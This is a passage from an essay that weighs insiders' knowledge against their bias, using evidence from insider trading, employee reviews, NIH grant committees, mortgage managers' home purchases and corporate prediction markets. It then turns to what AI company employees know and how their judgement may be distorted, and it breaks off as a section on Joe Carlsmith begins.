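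## What do insiders know that outsiders do not?

Staff who dismiss a critic often say she would agree with them if she knew what they know. The stock market offers one way to test whether company insiders do know more. A share price combines the estimates of thousands of outsiders, many of them professionals with a lot of money at stake. If insiders regularly beat the market when they trade their employer's shares, they probably know something those outsiders don't.

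### Executives who buy their own company's shares

American law requires a company's directors and senior officers to report their trades in its shares. In *Estimating the Returns to Insider Trading*, Jeng, Metrick and Zeckhauser (2003) collected 208,055 purchases and 350,174 sales made between 1975 and 1996. They imagined a fund that bought whatever these insiders bought, in the same proportions, and held each share for six months. They chose six months because an insider who buys and sells at a profit within that time has to give the profit to the company.

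The fund would have beaten the market by 11.2 percentage points a year. About a third of this came from the types of shares that insiders preferred, such as those of small companies. The rest, more than 6 percentage points a year, is a rough measure of what the insiders knew. Half of that remainder came within a month of the purchase, so outsiders seem to have quickly learned much of what the insiders knew. The law forbids trading on important information that isn't public, so insiders who obeyed it were not using their most valuable knowledge.

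By contrast, the shares that insiders sold did about as well as the market after the same adjustments. Lakonishok and Lee (2001), who studied almost the same period, also found that purchases predicted returns and sales did not, though in their data the effect came from smaller firms. Executives may still see bad news coming. Many receive much of their pay in shares, which they sell to spread their risk or to pay for a house, and those sales could easily hide a few made out of real worry. Jeng and colleagues note that many earlier researchers found poor returns after several insiders at one company had sold heavily.

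### What do junior staff know?

Top executives' purchases did not earn significantly more than those of other directors and officers. Purchases by lower-level employees also suggest that useful knowledge isn't confined to the top. Many companies let ordinary employees buy shares through a payroll plan. Babenko and Sen (2016), in *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?*, found that shares in the quarter of companies where lower-level employees bought the most stock this way did 10 per cent better over the following year than shares in the quarter where they bought the least. The employees invested small sums. An earlier version of the research covered 460 firms, where contributions averaged about $1,630 per employee a year, according to NCEO's *New Research on ESPPs*.

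Stock options provide a similar test. An option lets an employee buy shares at a fixed price, so an employee who expects the shares to rise has a reason to wait before using it. Huddart and Lang (2003), in *Information distribution within firms*, studied the option decisions of more than 50,000 employees at seven companies. When few employees were using their options, the company's shares returned 10 per cent more over the next six months than when many were. Junior employees' decisions predicted returns at least as well as senior employees'. Huddart and Lang could not say what the junior staff knew, and seven companies is a small sample.

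Senior people may also know more than their trades reveal, because regulators and journalists watch them closely. Hvide and Nielsen (2026) studied executives ranked just below those whose trades become public. Alpha Architect reports that these executives earned large abnormal returns when they bought their employer's shares.

*Employees and stock returns* used the CVs of people who had worked at public companies to track when ordinary staff left. Departures predicted lower earnings per share, which professional analysts repeatedly failed to foresee. The results depended on particular groups, such as scientists, engineers and middle managers. This supports the earlier suggestion that outsiders should look at who leaves a company as well as what the remaining staff think of it.

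These are averages, and they leave room for companies like Enron, whose employees kept more than half of their pension savings in its shares.

### Anonymous reviews

Employees also reveal what they know without trading. On the website Glassdoor, they rate their employers anonymously and can predict how business will go over the next six months. Green, Huang and colleagues (2019) found that companies whose ratings improved later earned higher stock returns than companies whose ratings fell. Changes in ratings also helped predict whether the next quarter's earnings would surprise investors.

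The details suggest that the reviewers had real information and were not just in a good mood. The effect came mainly from current employees and was stronger for those who worked in the same state as the headquarters. It was related to their opinions of senior management and career opportunities, but not of work-life balance.

Huang, Li and Markov (2018), in *What Do Employees Know?*, found that employees' six-month predictions helped forecast a company's operating performance. The predictions were more useful when they came from a larger and more varied group of employees. They also predicted bad news better than good news, which suggests that insiders can anticipate trouble.

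Managers don't necessarily know what their staff know. *The Information Asymmetry between Top Management and Rank-and-File Employees* measures this gap by comparing managers' earnings forecasts with the predictions their employees post on Glassdoor. An outsider who reads a few hundred of these reviews may therefore learn something the chief executive has missed.

Most of this research is about profit, but the insider argument is about harm. Campbell and Shang (2021) come closer to that argument in *Tone at the Bottom*, which studies corporate misconduct. Their example is Wells Fargo, the American bank caught in 2016 after opening two million fake accounts. They reasoned that many employees of such a company know about the misconduct, or at least the pressures that lead to it, and that some of this knowledge shows in what they write. They analysed the text of Glassdoor reviews statistically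 and built measures that distinguished companies at high risk of misconduct from those at low risk.

None of this rules out bias. Suppose the employees of every company overestimate next year's growth by 5 percentage points. A company whose staff predict 12 per cent will still tend to grow faster than one whose staff predict 8 per cent, so the predictions will help an investor choose between them. Researchers who compare companies, or one company at different times, can therefore show that employees have information, but not that their estimates are right on average.

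### Reviewers who know more and favour their own field

To weigh knowledge against bias, a researcher has to measure both in the same people. The economist Danielle Li did this in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), which studied the committees of working scientists who score applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. A neurotoxicologist on a committee can probably judge a neurotoxicology project better than her colleagues, but she may also think that neurotoxicology deserves more money.

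Li separated the two effects by looking at how an application's chance of funding changed with its quality. If reviewers are biased towards their own field, applications from that field should do better at every level of quality. If reviewers know more about their own field, quality should affect funding more in that field, which helps good applications and hurts poor ones.

Li needed a measure of quality that also covered rejected applications. The R01 grants she studied require such advanced preliminary results that scientists often publish the work even if they don't get the money. She searched for papers by each applicant on the same topic as the application, published no later than a year after the review, and counted their citations. Papers that appeared so soon could hardly have depended on the grant. As a check, she compared funded and unfunded applications with the same score and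 found no systematic difference in their measured quality.

Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But good scientists are cited more often, so applicants with many close reviewers might just be better scientists. To account for this, she compared applicants who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among them. Permanent members serve for four years and usually give the first opinion on eight to ten applications per meeting, while temporary members do so for one or two. Permanent members have more influence, but the two groups have similar publication records.

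Li's data covered 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005, of which about a quarter succeeded. For a given total number of close reviewers, each additional permanent reviewer among them raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points. Li attributed about 0.5 points of this to bias, as much as an applicant would gain from an increase in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation. But the committees also judged the quality of these applications more accurately. An extra 100 citations raised the chance of funding by 0.67 points when no permanent reviewer was close to the applicant, and by 1.09 points when one was.

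Li then estimated what would have happened if the committees had treated applicants with close permanent reviewers like everyone else, which would have removed both the favouritism and the extra knowledge. About 2,500 applications would have had a different result. The number of successful applicants with close permanent reviewers would have fallen by 4.5 per cent, so bias was helping them. But the funded research would have produced 2 to 3 per cent fewer publications and citations. The grants in the sample cost more than $34 billion, so if all citations are worth the same, the loss would be between $0.7 billion and $1 billion.

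The advantage of expertise here is fairly small. The published version of Li (2017) concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at around 3 per cent and reports Li's warning that favouritism may discourage newcomers from entering a field. Citations can also hide bias. If scientists cite famous colleagues because they are famous, a committee that favours those colleagues will appear to have chosen well.

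Reviewers aren't always kinder to work close to their own. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) mentions a blinded experiment in which they judged such applications more harshly than others. Experts may be harsher because they know what is wrong with a proposal or because they see its author as a rival.

NIH reviewers are insiders in their field, but they don't work for the people they judge. The NIH's conflict-of-interest rules exclude an applicant's co-authors and colleagues from the discussion and the vote. An engineer who assesses the safety of her own company has the kind of tie these rules forbid, so Li's data can't show whether her knowledge would still outweigh her bias. Li raised a similar doubt about bank regulators who come from Wall Street. According to Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), she thought their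 bias might well do more harm than their expertise did good, but that nobody yet knew.

Her paper also includes a model of when a committee should listen to a biased adviser. In a simple version, each application's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the committee wants to fund only those above 60. The committee can't judge quality, but its adviser can, and she recommends everything above 50 because she likes the field. The applications she recommends have an average quality of 75, so the committee should follow her advice, even though it will sometimes fund a project below 60. If she recommended everything above 20, the average would fall to 60 and her advice would be useless. A committee that knows its adviser is biased may therefore still do much better with her than without her.

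### How much bias can knowledge outweigh?

The same trade-off applies to estimates. Each of a person's estimates is off by her bias plus a random error that differs from one estimate to the next. If *b* is the bias and *e* the random error, the squared error is (*b* + *e*)², which equals *b*² + 2*be* + *e*². Random errors average zero, so over many estimates the middle term disappears. The average of *e*² is the square of the scatter, where scatter means the standard deviation of the random errors. This gives a simple formula:

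average squared error = bias² + scatter²

Suppose an outsider's estimates have no bias but a scatter of 10 units, so her average squared error is 100. An insider's estimates have a scatter of only 4, which contributes 16 to his average squared error. He is more accurate as long as his bias is less than the square root of 84, or about 9.2 units, which is more than twice his scatter.

| Insider's bias | Insider's average squared error | Outsider's average squared error |
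|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 100 |
| 3 | 25 | 100 |
| 6 | 52 | 100 |
| 9.2 | about 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 160 | 100 |

If the outsider is biased too, the insider can be more biased and still match her accuracy. With a bias of 5, her average squared error would be 125, and his bias could be as large as 10.4 before his error exceeded hers. Defenders of insiders can fairly point out that critics tend to compare a biased insider with an imaginary unbiased outsider.

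Averaging many people's estimates changes the comparison, because it reduces scatter but not bias. If 25 insiders each have a bias of 6 and a scatter of 4, their average has a squared error of about 37, almost all of it from bias. Three unbiased outsiders, each with a squared error of 100, would do slightly better, at about 33, if their errors were independent. But outsiders' errors are seldom independent, because they all lack the same inside information. If a shared error accounts for 64 of each outsider's 100, the squared error of their average cannot fall below 64, however many outsiders there are. A single insider, with a squared error of 52, would be more accurate.

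Squared error also gives a false alarm and a missed danger equal weight. Suppose a company ought to stop a project if the danger is above 45 units, and the true figure is 50. An insider whose estimates average 44, with a scatter of 4, will call the project safe about 60 per cent of the time. An unbiased outsider with a scatter of 10 will make that mistake only about 31 per cent of the time, although her average squared error is nearly twice his. If the true figure is 40, she'll raise a false alarm about 31 per cent of the time, and he almost never will. So when missing a danger does far more harm than a delay, the outsider can be the better judge to rely on, even though her estimates are less accurate.

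### What is a job at an AI company worth in information?

Using the formula for an AI company requires knowing how much better informed its employees are than outsiders. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (Buck and Anders, 2026), a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers an estimate. Buck, who drafted the post, compares all the private information he would get as an employee of a leading AI company with a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise learn about AI some months from now, including rumours. He thinks the crystal ball would have to see about two and a half months ahead to be equally useful for making AI go well.

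Buck's answer applies to someone in his position. He constantly talks to researchers at AI companies and hears a lot of gossip, so a journalist or a civil servant would presumably learn much more than he would from working at one. Employees don't learn everything, because companies restrict some information to particular teams and the most interesting secret may belong to a competitor. Buck guesses that a technical employee's knowledge is closer to the chief executive's than to that of an outside researcher like him.

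Buck considers safety work the most important area in which employees know more than outsiders. They know how their company trains its models to behave as intended, what goes wrong and how the company responds. For example, companies have published little about how they carry out character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Employees can also see which colleagues are trustworthy and how people react to evidence that a model is misbehaving. He thinks outsiders find this hard to judge even though it isn't really secret. Some employees he knows have moderately changed their views on the risk because of what they learned inside, while others say it made little difference.

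Second, employees have sometimes known what models can do long before outsiders. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. It also kept o1, a model that was much better than its predecessors in some areas, secret for about ten months. But Buck thinks competition now forces companies to release models soon after they finish testing them. When he wrote, Anthropic had not released Mythos, but it had published test results within a month of starting to use it internally. Employees can be surprised too. The success of ChatGPT seems to have astonished even the people who built it.

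Buck ranks algorithms and model designs last. He argues that models anyone can download aren't far behind the secret ones, and that most of what matters for safety doesn't depend on the details of a model's design. But he lists some exceptions. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which helped predict progress in AI, before Google DeepMind published them. OpenAI was also secretive at first about using reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to make models reason at length before they answer.

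Several readers objected in the comments under the post. One argued that reading a company's secrets is less useful than being able to run experiments there and learn from the results. Another said that insiders may work on an idea for years before the company knows whether it will succeed, and had the impression that companies had kept many trade secrets from the public. A third suggested that working at an AI company can make some things harder to understand, because employees who are sure they have the secret to some capability may ignore outside research on it.

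Buck is well informed, but two and a half months is his guess, and he says he isn't very sure of it. It is close to the median answer from the company staff he asked, though he would like someone to do a proper survey. He was also estimating how useful the information is for making AI go well, which is a broader question than whether a particular company is dangerous. For the narrower question, what employees know about their colleagues might matter more than any technical secret.

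If he is roughly right, even a modest bias can make insiders less accurate than well-connected outsiders. If such an outsider has a scatter of 5 units and an employee has a scatter of 4, the employee is more accurate only if his bias is below 3. The limit was 9.2 when the outsider's scatter was 10. An employee could therefore be right to trust his own judgement over a newspaper columnist's but wrong to trust it over that of a specialist who talks to the employee's colleagues every week.

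Buck expects the gap to shrink a little at first, as competition pushes companies to release models faster, but thinks it may later grow much wider. If a company's own AI systems sped up its research and gave it a secure lead, it would have less reason to release its best models. Companies may also sell more finished products that reveal little about the models underneath, and outsiders might stop hearing gossip. Laws could narrow the gap. California's SB 53, for instance, requires companies to report to the state every three months on risks from models they use internally.

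Each month of foresight would also be worth more if progress were faster. If AI research ran at four times its present speed, two and a half months would bring as much change as ten months do now. Buck warns that outsiders might not learn of a decision until it was too late to reverse it.

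## When insiders' judgements can be scored, how good are they?

The formula for bias and scatter is useful only if you know how large each one is, and measuring them requires judgements whose outcomes are now known. Few insiders publish forecasts about their employer, but they make private decisions that depend on what they expect, and a few companies have rewarded staff for betting correctly on how projects would turn out.

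### Did mortgage managers see the crash coming?

House prices in twenty large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 per cent by the end of 2011. Banks had contributed to the boom through securitisation, which meant bundling thousands of mortgages and selling investors the right to the repayments. The official inquiry into the financial crisis wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions" in the years before the collapse. That would mean people in the business knew about the danger and carried on, but they may instead have believed that prices would keep rising.

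Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, examined the decisions these managers made about their own homes. A manager who expects a crash has good reason to sell her holiday house, whatever her job requires her to say about the market. Her home is also a large part of her wealth, so she has a strong incentive to get the decision right.

Cheng and colleagues picked 400 managers from the list of about 1,760 people registered for the industry's main conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were vice-presidents or managing directors who traded or valued mortgage securities. The researchers chose this level because these managers were close to the housing market. Top executives had rarely written the emails, later turned up by lawsuits, that called the securities garbage. The researchers deliberately included many people from firms at the centre of the crisis,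 such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide. They used public records to trace every home the managers had owned between 2000 and 2010.

They then did the same for two groups with no special knowledge of housing. The first was 400 equity analysts who worked for similar financial firms and also did well in the boom, but studied companies other than housebuilders. The second was 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property, matched to the managers by location and by age to within five years (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2013, online appendix).

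A manager who foresaw the crash could have sold a home before it happened, which Cheng and colleagues call market timing. But moving is expensive, and a manager could be sure that prices would fall without knowing when, so Cheng and colleagues also looked for caution. A cautious manager would keep her home but avoid buying a second one or moving somewhere more expensive.

| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Mortgage managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
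|---|---|---|---|
| Sold without replacing, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sold without replacing, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Sold without replacing, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought a second or dearer home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Bought a second or dearer home, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Bought a second or dearer home, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers showed no sign of timing the market or being cautious. They sold less often than the analysts in all three years, and they bought more often than either the analysts or the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for how many people already owned several homes, Cheng and colleagues found that the managers made 6.8 more of these purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts did in 2005. That gap is too large to put down to chance, but the adjusted gaps with the analysts in 2004 and 2006, and with the lawyers, could be due to chance.

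The gap between managers' and analysts' home buying was wider in the riskier market. Prices rose and fell much further in Los Angeles than in New York. In 2004 and 2005, managers who owned property in Southern California made about 22 more purchases a year per 100 homeowners than analysts there, while the difference around New York was about 5. The Southern California comparison covers only 52 people, so the figure of 22 is a rough estimate.

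Cheng and colleagues also worked out what each person would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000 and never trading. By the end of 2010, trading had lowered the managers' returns by an average of 3.8 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points for both the analysts and the lawyers. After adjusting for age, the managers did 2.7 points worse than the analysts and 1.8 points worse than the lawyers, though the second difference could easily be due to chance.

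Trading lowered returns by 7.2 points for the managers who issued mortgage securities and by 1.6 points for those who bought them as investors. If the issuers had known the securities were bad, they should have protected themselves better than the investors did. Managers at the firms whose shares did worst in the crisis also did worse with their own homes than managers at the firms whose shares did best.

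### What else could explain the purchases?

The managers may have bought houses simply because they had more money. Their average income when buying a home rose by 37 per cent between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with 16 per cent for the analysts. But a manager who expected the housing market to collapse should have expected her bonuses to stop, and bought a cheaper home relative to her current income. The managers' average ratio of house price to income instead rose from 3.2 before the boom to 3.4 during it, and the analysts' ratio rose by the same amount. These figures come from mortgage applications, which probably understate what people in finance earn.

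Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the managers had borrowed a larger share of the price, or bought in states where a lender can't pursue a borrower for the rest of the debt. They would be expected to have done one or the other if they had foreseen a crash and planned to leave their lenders with the loss. In 2007 and 2008 the managers were quicker than the other groups to sell homes they had bought in the boom, but this was mostly because some had lost their jobs. The managers had apparently expected their high incomes to last.

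Cheng and colleagues note limits to what can be inferred from these purchases. The managers were not subprime borrowers, the people with poor credit whose loans set off the crisis, so a manager could have thought those loans were terrible while expecting prices in her own suburb to keep rising. The researchers also couldn't see the managers' other finances, and some managers may have bet against housing in other ways, although such bets were difficult and costly. Even someone who reasoned perfectly from everything the managers knew might have missed the bubble.

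There was also only one crash, and managers who read the same reports and talked to the same colleagues may have made a single shared mistake. The list of attendees at the 2006 conference in Las Vegas would also leave out anyone who had grown alarmed in 2004 and left the industry.

Subject to these limits, the study is evidence against the idea that the typical manager knew a general crash was coming and kept quiet. It doesn't support the idea that outsiders knew better, because the lawyers and analysts also lost money by trading. The managers had detailed information about mortgages and did no better than people without it. Perhaps that information was about the wrong thing, since someone can know how often borrowers in each postcode have missed payments without knowing what happens when house prices fall everywhere at once.

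### What happened when employees bet on their own projects?

A prediction market combines many people's forecasts into one. Staff might trade a contract that pays $1 if a project meets its deadline and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70 cents then implies about a 70 per cent chance of success. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) examined such markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous company that makes basic materials.

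Cowgill and Zitzewitz's 2013 draft of *Corporate Prediction Markets* describes the three companies' markets. Google let all its employees trade, and 1,465 did between 2005 and 2007. They bet mainly on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time or reaching a certain number of Gmail users. They used play money, which bought them tickets in a raffle with prizes worth $10,000 a quarter. Ford invited staff in relevant departments to forecast weekly sales of six models and to predict which proposed features would appeal to focus groups of customers. The third company hand-picked 57 traders and asked them mostly about the wider economy.

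The markets did well against the companies' own experts. At Ford, the squared error of the market's sales forecasts was about 25 per cent lower than that of the official forecasts, which the company uses to plan production. But the comparison rests on only 78 forecasts, and the published introduction, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015), gives a p-value of 0.104. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

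The gain at Google was about as large and very unlikely to be due to chance. At the third company it was 8 or 9 per cent. However, the expert forecasts used for comparison were weaker at both companies. The experts had only divided the possible results into ranges they thought equally likely, or picked a middle value for people to bet above or below, and they may not have spent long on it.

Because these experts were also insiders, the comparison shows that a crowd of employees can improve on the company's official view, but not how either would have done against outsiders. The result fits the earlier evidence that junior staff know things that don't reach the top. At one meeting, a Google executive admitted that the company had failed for six quarters in a row to hire somebody to lead an important project, and that employees' bets had put its chances very low. He joked that he was "shocked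 and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Google changed its plans and met the goal that quarter.

### Where the optimism was

Google's prediction markets were accurate compared with the alternatives, but too optimistic. On average, the price of the best outcome for the company was about 10 percentage points too high. The bias varied widely by subject and was strongest in bets on whether projects would finish on time. By a rough calculation from the draft's estimates, projects priced at a 50% chance of meeting their deadline met it about a quarter of the time.

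Traders showed no clear bias when betting on how many people would use a product or how good it would be. They were too pessimistic when betting on news from outside the company, such as what a competitor would do. The third company's traders, who also bet on outside events, showed almost no bias of any sort, though they had been hand-picked and had much more practice.

Ford's employees made a similar mistake about their own ideas. They bet on whether features such as an in-car vacuum cleaner would win enough support from focus groups, and the features that divided the staff almost never did. Prices were on average about 11 points too high. These markets ran for only two weeks, and betting on success always meant buying, so some of the apparent optimism may reflect a preference for buying over selling. The abstract of the published version mentions optimism only at Google.

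An employee can therefore be good at forecasting the economy but poor at predicting when her own team will finish a project. The insider argument is about people's judgement of their own organisation, and a company's staff could have an excellent record of forecasting other things without being reliable about the risks the company creates.

### Who was optimistic and who made money?

Cowgill and Zitzewitz used job information from Google and a survey of employees' friendships to identify traders who worked on the project in question or were friends of someone who did. These two groups made about 10 per cent of the trades.

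| Trader at Google | Bets compared with other traders' | Profits compared with other traders' |
|---|---|---|
| Works on the project | Possibly more optimistic | No clear difference |
| Friend of someone on the project | More optimistic | No clear difference |
| Engineer or programmer | No clear difference | Higher |
| Joined Google more recently | More optimistic | No clear difference |
| Based at headquarters | Probably less optimistic | No clear difference |

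In the introduction to their draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz simplify their results slightly. They contrast optimistic project members and their friends with long-serving engineers at headquarters, who were less optimistic and made more money. In the detailed results, engineers made the profits, but it was long-serving staff, and probably headquarters staff, who were less optimistic. Project members' bets leaned towards optimism about as much as their friends' did, but the estimate for project members is too uncertain to rule out chance.

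People who worked on a project presumably knew the most about it, yet they made no detectable profit by betting on it. If they had useful private information, something offset its advantage. Their colleagues in engineering knew how such projects usually go and had less at stake in this one. These colleagues resemble the well-connected outsider who talks to employees every week, except that they were also Google employees.

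Project members may not have believed in their own bets. The prices appeared on the front page of Google's internal website, so a team that was running late had a reason to bid up its own chances where managers would see them. Cowgill and Zitzewitz think this probably explains part of the optimism. But they also found that when Google's share price rose by 2 per cent, prices for good outcomes were about 3 or 4 points higher the next day, and that the effect was gone a day later. A team trying to impress its managers would have no more reason to do so on the day after a rise, and real good news about the company would have affected prices for longer. Some of the optimism therefore seems to have come from a good mood, and people in a good mood generally believe what they are saying.

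Moods and opinions can also spread between colleagues. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found strong correlations between the trades of Google employees who sat within a few feet of each other. The employees may have been sharing useful information, but their bets were not independent.

### Why the bias disappeared

The optimism in Google's markets was greatest when they opened, and by the end of the period Cowgill and Zitzewitz could no longer find any. This was partly because traders got their results every quarter. Those who had done badly tended to stop trading, while those who had done well were more likely to return and less likely to bet on good news, and they continued to do well. At Ford, traders with more practice also earned more.

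Selection also affected who traded in Google's markets, but there people left because they had been wrong, which improved the average judgement. In the earlier example of the alarmed engineer, people leave a company because of what they believe, whether or not they are right. Sorting people by accuracy was possible only because the markets' questions were settled quickly, and people judging the risk of a rare disaster get no such quick feedback.

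These results may make corporate prediction markets look more accurate than they generally are. *Corporate prediction markets work well, given time*, a 2015 blog post on Sex, Drugs and Economics, notes that Cowgill and Zitzewitz could study only companies that agreed to share their data, and that markets with poor forecasts probably don't last long enough to study. But markets with good forecasts can close too, as Google's and Ford's had by the time the article came out. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also knew of four companies where senior managers had shut down or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project.

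Google's traders were not typical of its workforce. Cowgill and colleagues report that engineers and other employees who were good with numbers took part more and did better. Cowgill had helped to set up the markets while working at Google, and his co-author Zitzewitz had spent part of 2008 there as a visiting scientist.

### People who predict their own deadlines

Psychologists had studied optimism about deadlines, which they call the planning fallacy, long before Google's employees bet on their own deadlines. The best-known experiments are in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* by Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994). In one of them, students finishing a thesis predicted on average that they would need 34 days, but they took 56. Even their estimates of how long it would take if everything went as badly as possible averaged only 49 days.

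Buehler and colleagues asked other students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. Most took the inside view, describing the steps they planned to take and saying little about how long similar work had taken them before. When they did remember missing a deadline, they tended to blame something unusual, such as a computer breaking down, which gave them no reason to expect another delay. The bias disappeared when the researchers had students recall their past experience and connect it to their prediction.

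In the last experiment, observers predicted how long other people would take. They paid more attention to the other person's past delays and did not share the optimism, but they erred in the opposite direction, expecting the work to take longer than it did. This is a closer test of insiders against outsiders than either of the field studies, because both groups predicted the same thing and the researchers could check the answer.

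If a report's author says it will be ready in 10 days and a sceptical colleague says 20, their manager would be unwise to accept either estimate as it stands. She could do better by checking how late the author's last five reports were. If they took one and a half times as long as he had promised, she should expect this one in about 15 days. That correction uses both his knowledge of the work and his record, but it requires a record. It also corrects only for optimism about finishing a task, and someone who is always late may still be a careful judge of what could go wrong afterwards.

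### Scored forecasts about AI

The next step is to ask employees of AI companies and informed outsiders the same questions about AI, then score their answers once the outcomes are known. The closest well-known comparison is a large forecasting tournament run in 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit. It brought together experts in several fields and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Among other things, participants forecast how well AI systems would do on three standard tests by the middle of 2025, and whether one would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

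AI did better than most of the participants expected. The institute found that the experts had on average given a probability of 24.6 per cent to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts did so by less. This gives some support to the defenders of insiders, and weakens the suspicion that people who work on AI always expect too much of it.

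But an expert on AI is not necessarily an insider. The experts qualified by knowing the subject, so an academic or a researcher at a non-profit could be included as easily as an employee of OpenAI. The four questions were also about what AI would be able to do, and someone could predict every test score correctly but still badly underestimate the risks of what her company will do with the model.

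In its first results, in 2025, the institute's later panel on AI reported no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. That is mild evidence against a large gap in belief between insiders and outsiders. However, "industry" covers many more firms than the few that train the most capable models. Neither of these comparisons scores AI companies' employees separately from informed outsiders, so they don't show which group is more accurate or in which direction each tends to err.

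A good comparison would need many questions. Ford's 78 forecasts were not quite enough to confirm a 25 per cent difference in squared error. Questions about AI are also less independent than they look, because one unexpectedly good model can make twenty forecasts wrong at once.

Scoring forecasts of disasters directly would be harder still. Suppose the true chance of a serious accident at a company is 5 per cent a year. Every year, a critic correctly says 5 per cent and an employee says 1 per cent. There is a 60 per cent chance that ten years will pass without an accident. In that case the employee will have the better score, with an average squared error of 0.0001 against the critic's 0.0025, even though the critic was right. If there is one accident in the ten years, the critic will have the better score, with an average squared error of about 0.093 against the employee's 0.098.

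Researchers could learn more, and sooner, from questions that can be scored every few months, such as how many serious faults testers will find in the next model or whether the company will finish its safety tests before the launch date. Google's results suggest asking both employees who work on the model and colleagues elsewhere in the company, since the two groups may make different mistakes.

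## What does the record of AI companies show?

Without a scored comparison between AI companies' employees and informed outsiders, anyone judging these insiders has to rely on what they say about their workplaces and how their companies have behaved. An employee's assurance that she is unbiased is of little use, because her job may have changed her views without her noticing. Her saying that her colleagues are biased is more useful, because she may lose their goodwill by saying it and outsiders learn what to look for.

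### A safety researcher on his own workplace

Leo Gao, the OpenAI employee who posts as leogao, has written that the thinking of safety researchers inside AI companies is extremely distorted, and that people deciding where to do safety research should count this as a drawback of working there. When readers asked for examples, he gave several. Researchers have an incentive to do work that makes models more capable or can go into a product. Once a method works, they have an incentive not to think too hard about how it might eventually fail. They come to see it as good to help the company go faster and win, a habit he considered especially bad at Anthropic. They trust what they can observe much more than abstract arguments. They find it easy to justify their work as a tiny improvement to something huge, and they attempt fewer ambitious projects. They also overestimate what people inside know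 and dismiss work done elsewhere.

A reader replied by quoting Daniel Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger about secret clearances, and Gao said it matched his experience exactly. He added that most employees have not been at an AI company for two or three years, which is how long Ellsberg thought it took to learn the limits of secret information. Buck's estimate that a job at an AI company gives employees about two and a half months of foresight also suggests they could easily overrate what they know.

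In his comments under *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, Gao had explained how some of these pressures work. OpenAI gives more resources to work that is obviously useful to the company. A project on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, does much better if its researchers can argue that it will improve the model's abilities or prevent an embarrassing failure in the current product. He thought this probably explained why so much work used the language of alignment but applied it to the next model rather than to AGI. As a result, the company learns less about the larger danger, even if its researchers believe nothing false about AGI.

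Gao also guessed that the vast majority of people at OpenAI do not regard extinction as a serious possibility, and that most don't really take AGI seriously either. One reader found this insane, since the heads of the companies publicly warn of extinction, and asked whether discussing it was taboo. Gao instead thought that most people care about their pay, their colleagues and their families, and don't settle deep philosophical disagreements at work. For comparison, he doubted that the average Amazon employee has strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. If he is right, a survey of all OpenAI's staff would mostly collect the opinions of people who have hardly considered the question, and the large number of responses would add little to its value.

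Where OpenAI had divided its staff into compartments, Gao didn't think this had so far made the difference between worrying and not worrying for many people. Teams in a big company don't talk to one another by default, and when they do, they seldom change course unless someone senior pushes them. His account therefore supports selection and incentives as causes of mistaken belief more than it supports the explanation that each team knows one harmless-looking fact.

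He suggested one way to check his claim. He said the typical employee often underestimates both how fast AI will progress and how alarming its alignment failures will be. A reader replied that plenty of outsiders have underestimated progress too. The 2022 forecasting tournament supports that reply, since the superforecasters underestimated progress by more than the experts did. On alignment failures, another reader suggested that employees may think a released model behaves well because they have seen unreleased ones behave much worse, in which case inside information would itself cause the bias.

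Gao thinks LessWrong, an online forum where many of the critics write, also has distortions, in roughly the opposite direction. He recommends spending time in both places and correcting for both. A reader objected that people can easily make themselves look like the reasonable middle if they don't define the two ends in advance. Gao answered that he wasn't recommending the middle in general. He would not divide his time between atheists and religious believers, for instance, and he considers LessWrong much closer to sane.

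Another reader pointed out that company staff could make almost the same accusation against their critics, leaving each side with its original opinion. This reader guessed that the distortion was greater inside the companies but wanted a better way to find out. Gao's testimony is valuable because he works at one of them, but he is one person writing for a forum that was likely to agree with him. A third reader remarked that if the distortion were real, we would expect people not to notice it. That argument fails because we would also expect them to notice nothing if there were no distortion.

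### What Joe Carlsmith expected the job to do to him

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, spent almost seven years at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, where he wrote at length about the risks of AI. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. Before he started, he published an account of how the job might affect him. Outsiders rarely have a dated record like this of what an employee believed before joining a company.

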